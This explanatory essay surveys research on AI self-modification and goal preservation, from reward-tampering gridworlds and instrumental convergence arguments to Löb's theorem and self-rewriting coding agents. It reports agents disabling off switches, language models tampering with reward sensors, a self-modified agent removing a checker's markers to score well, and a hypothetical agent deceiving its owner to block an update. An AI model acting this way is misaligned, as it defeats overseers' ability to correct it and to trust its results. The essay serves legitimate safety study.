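Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their wellbeing, so he does not want to fool himself about how they are.

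In one of his examples, an agent scores 1 whenever its last act matches the position of a switch, which it can observe through a sensor. The switch resets at random every four steps. An agent that watches the switch can predict it correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its sensor, which would let it score 1 every time if it scored matches with the sensor reading. But it scores matches with the switch in its model, so it leaves the sensor alone, because without a working sensor it would have to guess and would average only 0.5.

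Hibbard supports this approach with two examples, not a general proof. The designer has to describe the switch, or the dogs, well enough for the agent to find them in the model it builds. If the world were fully predictable, an agent that had learned how the world worked would no longer have a reason to keep its sensors accurate.

Even without these gaps, a realistic agent may remove features its designers wanted. Random exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. If its prior was wrong, it may then never find out.

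### When the original goal is wrong

All this assumes that the original utility function is worth keeping. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate what happens when it isn't with a gridworld, a simple simulated environment in which an agent moves between squares. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip either sign itself by standing on a particular square.

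| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both signs positive | Rocks and diamonds |
| Realistic | Avoids the user and both squares | Rocks |
| Ignorant | Neither seeks nor avoids any change | Diamonds |

The first agent reasons like the hedonistic chess player. The realistic agent protects a mistaken reward function. The ignorant agent does what the user wanted, because it plans as if its present reward function will always guide its actions, so it has no reason to take a detour around the user. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between a realistic and an ignorant design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

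The realistic agent's behaviour depends on three assumptions about its reward function. The reward function must not affect the world directly, as it would if other agents could read it and respond. It must not give the agent any information about what will happen next. And it must score states of the world, not the reward functions that the agent will have later. If any of these assumptions fails, a realistic agent may have another reason to change its reward function. For example, it might make a change to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

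### How learning algorithms treat self-modification

Engineers rarely write one of these value functions into a system. They usually pick a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains an agent with rewards, and the algorithm determines how the agent treats changes to itself. In their 2018 literature review, Everitt and colleagues list common designs that violate the assumptions behind goal preservation.

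Model-free algorithms estimate the value of each act from the rewards that followed it in the past, rather than predicting future situations and scoring them with the present utility function. If a model-free chess agent found the bug by chance during training and received a reward of 1 in every game afterwards, its estimate for typing the command would climb towards 10, while its estimates for its best chess moves would stay at about 9. It would come to act like a hedonistic agent without considering whether to change its goal.

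Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, learn the value of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one, so they can overlook how a modification will affect the agent's later actions. Another problem arises when a system learns its reward function from people, because the learned function may give high scores to some self-modifications.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested the problem with off-policy learning. In their "whisky and gold" gridworld, reaching the gold earns 50 and ends the episode, each step costs 1, and a flask of whisky on the way earns 5. Drinking it makes the agent move at random 90% of the time. Two standard algorithms value the drink differently:

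Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the best act available next

Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the act the agent takes next

Suppose a sober agent needs 5 steps to get from the flask to the gold, and a drunk one needs 45 on average. Ignoring the discount, drinking gains 5 and loses 40 to the extra steps. Q-learning makes the ignorant calculation: it values the position after the drink as if the agent would still walk straight to the gold, so it counts only the gain. Sarsa learns from the steps the drunk agent takes, so its estimate includes the loss.

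The results fit this explanation. A deep-learning agent called Rainbow learned to drink the whisky when it used Q-learning, and learned to avoid it when the researchers switched it to Sarsa. It also quickly learned to avoid the whisky with Q-learning when each update used the rewards from three steps instead of one.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to Sarsa being on-policy, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent is following. Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation is incomplete in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Sarsa's formula is ambiguous when something interferes with the agent's acts, because "the act the agent takes next" could mean the one its policy selects or the one it carries out. Both versions are on-policy. Langlois and Everitt trained both on a smaller version of the gridworld, along with Q-learning and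 an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the act the policy selects | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the act carried out | No |
| Evolution strategy | No |

They also proved that the first two algorithms, if they try everything often enough, settle on the policy that would be best if nothing ever interfered with the agent's acts, so an agent using them can't learn to avoid damaging itself in this way. This limitation can be useful. In another gridworld, the same two algorithms left an off switch alone, while the other two learned to disable it.

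A designer can sometimes get both benefits. Q-learning ignores the whisky's effect because it updates on the random move the agent carried out. If it updates on the move the agent selected, it treats the drunkenness as part of the environment, where walking right often leads somewhere else, and the agent learns to stay sober. The designer can make this change for the whisky and leave the updates for the off switch as they are. This works only when the interference depends only on the agent's position and the move it selected. It wouldn't work if, say, a supervisor read the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to step in.

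### The same gridworlds with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these gridworlds to four language models from 2025, without training them on the task. All four did well on whisky and gold, averaging 43.8 to 47.9 against an estimated maximum of about 45. This doesn't show that they understood the danger, because the prompts contained only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves. The highest score is also suspicious, because a model that avoided the whisky would have to reach the gold in about two steps to average 47.9. If the estimated maximum is right, that model probably drank the whisky in many runs and suffered little from it.

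The models did much worse when they could tamper with their inputs. In one gridworld, the agent must water tomatoes, but stepping onto a square with a bucket makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.3, but its score based on the tomatoes it had actually watered averaged only 3.4. The two agents that Leike and colleagues trained in 2017 also learned to use the bucket.

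Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on four of the other gridworlds, using a method that compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. Evolution strategies also compare total rewards, so this method should likewise teach a model to avoid the whisky if some attempts avoid it. That may not happen, since in two of the four gridworlds the models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found and rarely or never tried the better one.

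*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also tests language models with whisky and gold, and describes the whisky to them only as an "item" worth 5. Hiding the whisky's effect is a good way to test whether an agent can learn about a self-modification from experience. To find out which utility function a model uses to judge a self-modification, researchers would have to tell it what the modification does.

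## Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

A realistic agent protects its utility function because its designer built it to judge changes by that function. Omohundro and Bostrom make the broader claim that almost any capable agent will protect its final goals. If they are right, we can predict that a system will protect its goals without knowing what they are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the usual example of an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and by default resists any tampering with that goal.

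### When changing a goal is the best way to achieve it

Bostrom himself describes four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose.

An agent can have reason to change its goals when others can see them. Suppose a supplier offers to deliver a part today for a payment of 6 tomorrow, and the part is worth 10 to the agent. An agent that cares only about keeping its costs down won't pay once it has the part, and a supplier who can see this won't deliver it. If the agent makes honouring its agreements a final goal, and lets the supplier verify the change, it gains 4. Bostrom suggests that agents could enforce deals with one another by openly changing their goals in this way.

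Other people may also have preferences about the agent's goals. An owner might want the agent to care about the safety of the worker next to the machine, and might reward it for doing so with more machines to look after. An agent could also change its goals to frustrate someone's wishes.

An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become one that acts out of compassion. If it isn't compassionate yet, it can achieve this goal only by changing.

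Finally, part of a utility function may take more resources to store or process than it is worth. Suppose the part that deals with floods uses resources worth 1 unit of utility a year. A flood comes once in 10,000 years, and having the right values then would save 500 units. That part is worth only 0.05 units a year on average, so the agent should delete it.

The argument that a realistic agent will protect its reward function excludes most of these cases by assumption.

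Gallow adds an example in which an agent can pursue its goal only by giving it up. The agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and at first wants only to push the left one as many times as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button makes it want only to push the left one. To keep its original goal, it would have to push the right button every time, so it would never do what it wants. If it pushes whichever button it currently wants to push, it will push the left one five times in nine rounds. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply here, because it assumes an agent can choose an act and a new utility function separately, but each button combines the two.

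In all these cases, the agent still judges the change by its present goals. The cases show that an agent's reasons to change its goals can outweigh its usual reason to protect them, but they don't cast doubt on that usual reason.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can drop a goal without making any mistake about how to achieve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument can rely only on means-rationality, because he wants it to cover intelligent agents with almost any goal, including goals that nobody has a good reason to adopt.

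Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has at the time.
2. As long as the agent still has the goal, dropping the goal has not yet caused it to fail.
3. Once the agent has dropped the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to take any means to that goal.
4. There is therefore no time at which an agent violates means-rationality by dropping a goal.

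In one of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers her some. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She didn't turn down any cake while she still had the goal, because there was none to eat on Monday.

A common view of everyday planning lends this some support. Suppose you intend to swim in a race and believe that you have to register online. If you keep that intention but don't intend to register, you are being incoherent. You can fix this by registering, but also by giving up the race.

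One objection is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday, when she still has the goal and knowingly ensures that she won't fulfil it. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to achieve its goal. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that drops its goal no longer has it when the goal goes unfulfilled.

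One critic responds by adapting another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows this and decides not to press the button. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides, because she still wants a blue wall and rejects a necessary means of getting one, even though she will no longer care about the wall by the time it is left unfinished.

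The critic has the stronger case. The argument being criticized begins with failing to take a means, but its second premise is about failing to achieve the goal, which can happen later. The swimmer example doesn't help either, because someone who gives up the race and then doesn't register no longer intends to swim, while Marian still wants a blue wall when she doesn't press the button.

The exception also looks odd when we compare it with a case of theft. Suppose Marian will keep her goal, but thieves will take her paint overnight unless she locks the shed. Southan and colleagues would presumably call it irrational to leave the shed unlocked. But leaving it unlocked has the same foreseeable effect on the wall as not pressing the button. If a blue wall is all she wants, she has equally good reason to lock the shed and to press the button.

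### What the goal covers

Whether an agent has a reason to keep a goal depends on how much of the future the goal covers. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts that each produce 10 paperclips today, but one also replaces its goal with baking cakes. If the agent cares only about today's paperclips, the acts are equally good. If it cares about the total over its lifetime, and could make 10 a day for 100 days, changing its goal would leave it with 10 paperclips instead of 1,000.

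The agent only has to look two days ahead to see a loss, since it would make 10 paperclips in that time instead of 20. Like the realistic agent, it could still make harmless changes. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone could drop the ban on killing if killing would never get it more paperclips.

Southan and colleagues' argument also applies to far-sighted agents. It depends on what Ronya counts as a failure, however much she thinks about Tuesday.

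| Ronya's decision on Monday | Times she turns down cake | Times she fails at a goal she has at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the goal | 1 | 0 |

If she wants to minimise the number of times she turns down cake, she should keep the goal. If she wants to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, she has no reason to prefer either option. A hedonistic agent would look for a goal that it could satisfy perfectly, because it counts successes as well as failures. The argument about timing doesn't imply that agents will do this, or change their goals at all.

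In an online discussion of the paper, Southan explains that its claim is only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from dropping a goal. Keeping the goal is still usually rational, because it usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. An AI system might also protect its goals for other reasons, such as people having built it with preferences like their own. But that argument depends on how people build AI systems, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to cover any likely superintelligence, however alien.

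Southan also doubts that having a final goal is in itself a reason to keep it, whether the agent is an altruist or an egoist. One possible reply is that wanting a wall to be blue next week normally means wanting it to be blue even if one no longer cares by then. But people do not want everything in this way. Someone who plans to have dessert tonight may be happy to skip it if the craving passes.

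An agent could have either kind of goal, and its designer has to choose. If its utility function scores the whole future by its present goal, the agent maximizes expected utility by pressing Marian's button, unless the drawbacks of pressing outweigh the benefits. If the function counts only failures to meet whatever goals the agent has at the time, pressing doesn't raise its expected utility. Neither agent violates the axioms of expected utility theory, so coherence alone doesn't require an agent to protect its goals.

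### Drawing desires at random

Even if rationality doesn't require every agent to protect its goals, it might make most agents do so. Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represents its desires by a utility function that scores every possible world, meaning every way that things might turn out, and treats that function as a random draw that meets three conditions:

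- The expected score is the same for every world.
- A world is as likely to score a given amount above this average as the same amount below it.
- The scores of some worlds tell us nothing about the scores of others.

Gallow also assumes that two different acts never lead to the same world, since the agent may care about how it gets a result. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to take a break to acquire more resources, even if those resources would be useful.

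Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. Each set of desires that favours act A over act B has a reversed set, in which every world scores as far below the average as it originally scored above it, or vice versa. The reversed set favours B by the same margin, and the draw is just as likely to produce it. So if the only options are to acquire resources or leave them alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

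With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow proves that if the scores follow a normal distribution, an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose act A could lead to any of a million equally likely worlds, while B and C each lead to one known world. A's expected utility will be very close to the average, so A is the best act only if both B and C fall below the average. The probability of this is about ¼, which leaves ⅜ each for B and C.

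In a decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being the best. An act must beat n − 1 rivals to be the best, and it has even odds against each. Beating some of them never makes it less likely to beat the rest. The minimum probability is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four, and about 0.1% for eleven.

### Why random desires favour keeping them

The odds are no longer even when an agent chooses first whether to change its desires and then what to do. Suppose the agent will be able to choose between prizes a and b. If it changes its desires first, it will choose a. It can therefore end up in one of three worlds:

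| First choice | World that results |
|---|---|
| Keep its desires | Gets a or b, whichever it now prefers, with its desires unchanged |
| Change its desires | Gets a, with its desires changed |

Keeping its desires gives the agent the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it one particular world. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the scores of all three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of keeping them is ⅔. With ten prizes instead of two, the probability would be 10/11, about 91%. These calculations assume that the agent foresees its later choices, as the sophisticated chooser did in Pay for Ignorance.

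The same reasoning makes an agent with random desires more likely to pick acts that lead to further choices, which is different from trying to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with playing and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and follows it is much more likely to play.

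Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. He considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he claims only that there is a bias towards it in many decisions. He doesn't go further because he has no way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

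### Goals that come from training

Nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random. Gallow acknowledges that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument.

His least realistic condition is that the scores of different worlds are unrelated. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably also like one with 1,001. In the choice between prizes, an agent might care a lot about which prize it gets and only slightly about whether its desires change. Half of such agents would prefer b, which they can get only by keeping their desires. The other half would prefer a, which they could get either way, so they would decide by their slight feelings about the change, and half of them would keep their desires. In total, three-quarters of these agents would keep their desires, compared with two-thirds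 before. If they had no feelings about the change, none would have a reason to change their desires.

More realistic goals can also weaken the bias. Developers could reward a system for accepting changes to its goals, which would make it more likely to prefer worlds in which it accepts them.

Some readers object that the even odds in one-off decisions are irrelevant, because resources and technology are useful for putting an agent in a better position to act later. This is a fair objection to treating those odds as evidence against Bostrom. Gallow's multi-step models do allow for later choices, but none includes an act like acquiring resources that the agent can then use for many purposes. The objection applies less to his result about keeping desires, because that model includes the later choice that makes keeping them worthwhile.

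### From what would help to what an agent will do

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it achieve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that this inference needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an act fits the goal, and concludes that both kinds undermine Bostrom's argument.

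If promoting a goal means making it more likely, then whether an act promotes a goal depends on which alternative we compare it with. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of achieving its goal if it accepts an update, 60% if it refuses, and 80% if it explains the problem to its owner and asks for a better update. Refusing promotes the goal compared with accepting, but not compared with asking. So we can't predict that the agent will refuse just because refusing is better for its goal than accepting.

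Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

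Something that serves one of an agent's final goals may not serve the whole set. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival.

This also applies to protecting goals. The agent that looks after machines would save 2.02 per machine by blocking the update that makes it count repairs as free. Suppose it can block the update only by deceiving its owner, and it assigns deception a penalty of 100. With 20 machines, blocking the update would save about 40, so the agent accepts the update. With 50 machines, blocking it would save 101, so the agent deceives its owner.

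An agent's other values may therefore restrain it only while the stakes are low. Thorstad calls it "rapid swamping" when an agent could value feasible gains enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He accepts that developers will probably build systems with somewhat flawed goals, but sees little evidence that the flaws will be this severe. Theorems about rational agents cannot settle this question, because it depends on how training turns out.

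He also criticises attempts to make the prediction by counting possible goals. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that for most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states, keeping options open is at least as good as closing them off. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down and stay in a single state forever, or enter one of two rooms where it can move between several states. Entering a room is better under most assignments. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same count, entering Dreamland is better under most assignments.

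If agents really would choose Dreamland, developers could easily make them harmless. But if agents would recognise that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, we can predict little about their choices from the number of states.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values shutdown at 3, the best state in one room at 2 and the best state in the other at 1 will shut down. It would enter a room if someone swapped the 3 with one of the other numbers, but that doesn't affect what it does with its actual values. The count would help predict its behaviour only if slightly different training could easily have produced the swapped values. Gallow's probability of ⅔ has the same limitation, because it applies to a trained system only if training is about as likely to produce one set of desires as another.

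## Checking that a rewritten successor serves the same goal

The theorem that realistic agents make only harmless modifications assumes that the agent knows how each possible successor would behave. A real program would have to work this out from the successor's code. It usually can't predict each action, because most rewrites are meant to produce a successor that finds better actions than the original could. The agent therefore needs a more general reason to expect that the successor's actions will serve the agent's goal.

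### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, that deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, what the designer knows about the environment, the program's initial code, and its utility function, which takes computing time into account.

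The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs. As soon as it proves that making a rewrite now would yield higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the program makes the rewrite. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the program leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for rewrites, so it doesn't always take the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and finds a rewrite that would save 1 unit per step but delete the searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite after 100 more steps that saves 3 units per step, leaving the code alone saves 2,700 units and the first rewrite saves only 1,000. As long as its axioms are true, the program can't prove that the first rewrite is better, so it keeps searching.

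The drawback is that the program has to pass up every change it cannot prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt useful changes without a proof.

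Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a program that accepts only proved improvements will miss infinitely many real ones. In their example, an agent scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing an agent that runs forever with one that outputs 1 is a real improvement, but for any formal system, there are some such agents that it cannot prove run forever.

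### Löb's theorem

A more specific problem arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve successors very like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an agent's only goal is that no machine explodes. It takes an action only if a formal system, T, proves that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent would like to reason as follows:

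1. If the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Whatever the successor does is therefore safe.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The agent needs the second because it doesn't know which proofs the successor will find. But the agent acts only on what T proves, so T would have to prove the second step about itself. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is possible only in cases where it is no help:

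If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

T can therefore prove that its safety proofs are reliable for a given action only if it already proves the action is safe. If T proved that its proofs were reliable for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "blowing up the machines is safe".

To see why, let P be any statement, and assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Using a method of Gödel's, we can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". T can then carry out this argument:

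1. If T proves L, it also proves "if T proves L, then P", because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
3. So if T proves L, it proves P.
4. By the assumption, P is true if T proves it. So if T proves L, then P.
5. The conclusion of step 4 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can therefore prove that it proves L, and step 4 then gives it a proof of P.

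A Gödel machine can still approve a rewrite whose effects it can work out in detail. It will have trouble approving a new proof searcher, because that searcher's behavior depends on proofs nobody has found yet.

Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't remove the obstacle in general. The 2026 paper *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* restates Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and also uses it to show that two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit of k, that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent is a copy of the program, finding such a proof would make the proof's conclusion true. By Critch's theorem, the proof exists if k is large enough, so both programs cooperate.

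### What it costs to avoid the obstacle

One workaround is for each successor to use a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉. After ten rewrites, the latest successor uses T₀ and can't approve another like itself. Starting with a stronger system only postpones the problem. Each successor can also prove less than the one before it.

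Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a parametric approach, in which every successor uses the same system. The system includes a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number, and an agent must prove that its action keeps the machines safe for the next κ steps. If the system proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude only that the statement holds for κ − 1, and only if κ is above zero.

Suppose the successor takes over one step from now. From the successor's proof of κ safe steps, the agent can conclude that there will be κ − 1 safe steps from that point. Adding the present step makes κ, which is what the agent had to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. Löb's theorem causes no problem here because the system never proves that κ is greater than zero.

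This also has a drawback, because the agent gets a guarantee for κ steps but can't say how large κ is. Such a guarantee suits a goal of avoiding something at every step, such as an explosion. But an agent that has to get a machine repaired within κ steps can't leave the job to its successor, because it can't prove that κ is greater than zero and that there is any time left.

A third option is to settle for high probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can therefore be almost sure that its successor's conclusions are right without accepting every statement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, replacing proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

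But small doubts add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of losing the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. The agent also needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what its own program will do.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory can't supply these credences, because it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces that requirement with one a computer can meet. It treats an agent's credences as market prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if false. A credence of 50% on a given day means traders can buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving new theorems.

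The traders are programs that must choose their trades in polynomial time, so their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker form of the Dutch book standard, since it ignores exploitation that would take too long to compute.

About one digit of π in ten is a 7, and there seems to be no quick way to predict which. If shares in the claim that the nth digit is a 7 stayed at 30 cents as n grew, a trader who sold one share for each digit would gain an average of 20 cents per share. If they stayed at 5 cents, a buyer would profit instead. The prices therefore have to approach 10 cents.

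Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that sets prices by simulating the traders. Each day, it combines their strategies and chooses prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

They also prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later credences. Roughly, and with an error that shrinks over time:

P(claim is true | later credence in the claim is above p) ≥ p

An agent that is still checking a machine's control software might assign a 20% probability to a bug. Conditional on its assigning a probability above 95% next month, its probability of a bug should be at least about 95%. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

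The agent can also handle sentences about its own credences, such as "on day n, the agent's credence in this sentence will be below 80%". This sentence would be true if the credence were 70% but false if it were 90%. As n grows, the agent's credence approaches 80% so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 80% it will fall on.

Similarly, the agent becomes almost sure that arithmetic contains no contradiction with a proof shorter than 2ⁿ symbols. The same is true for any other limit that a program can compute. But it never becomes certain that arithmetic contains no contradiction at all.

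These results hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is too inefficient to be practical. It also makes no decisions, not even about which claims to think about next. Even a successor whose beliefs can be trusted may not serve the same goal. The updated agent that counts repairs as free could be right about every machine and still repair all of them.

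### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of action. An agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They prove several results for updateless agents, which make choices using their original credences.

The simplest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because for any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. This condition on utility fails in an environment that penalises agents for the programming language they use.

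The result is less useful than it sounds, because an agent that has already chosen every future action doesn't need to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice. It is told which choice it is making, but by the second it has forgotten the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it presses red the other time, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. An agent that keeps pressing red for this reason would gain by rewriting itself to choose both presses together.

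Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume such problems don't arise. They also assume that each rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent never underestimates the value of its best later choice, even before it knows what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The last assumption is strong, and comes close to assuming the trust the theorem is supposed to explain.

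Logical induction might eventually provide a better basis, but it doesn't fit updateless agents well. Early on, a logical inductor can have almost any credences, so a policy that looks best by those credences may be terrible. This makes it a more serious problem that updateless theory has no rule for setting aside mathematical knowledge.

The agent also can't assign a probability to being in its present state of belief, which it would have to do to plan for each state it might be in. At any time, a logical inductor has credences in only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of them would be longer than any sentence on the list. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that deals with this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but have not proved one.

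### Keeping rewrites that do well on tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. It presents a system that rewrites the code of a programming agent built around a language model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round, it picks one as a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if the agent scores lower than its parent, because a later change may build on it. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, scored worse than their parents.

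A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The researchers did another run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark from the other run.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
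| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents' changes included more precise file editing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agents also added a record of earlier attempts and why they failed. The system did worse when the first agent made all the changes, and when each new agent had to build on the latest one instead of on any agent in the archive. This is good evidence that the agents became better at programming and that the improvements weren't specific to one benchmark.

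Other systems have extended the approach. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it picks parents or maintains its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that this has led to gains in several domains. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its descendants' results, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

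### Why a higher score is not enough

These results provide little evidence about whether goals survive self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the tools and instructions around a language model but never the model itself, so any goals the model had acquired in training did not change.

A test may fail to detect that a rewrite has changed an agent's goal. Suppose the agent that looks after machines installs the update that makes it count repairs as free. If every machine in the test is faulty, the original and updated agents will both repair all of them and get perfect scores. They would behave differently only with healthy machines.

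A rewritten agent can also exploit the test. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from making up the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers' checker relied on. The researchers warn that repeated self-modification could make misalignment worse if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety.

A series of rewrites can do damage even when no agent tries to cheat. Moser and colleagues construct an example of an agent that can at first solve every task, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each rewrite makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. The results with ten tasks are as follows.

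| Rewrites accepted | Tasks solved in time (test score) | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks not solved | All tasks solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
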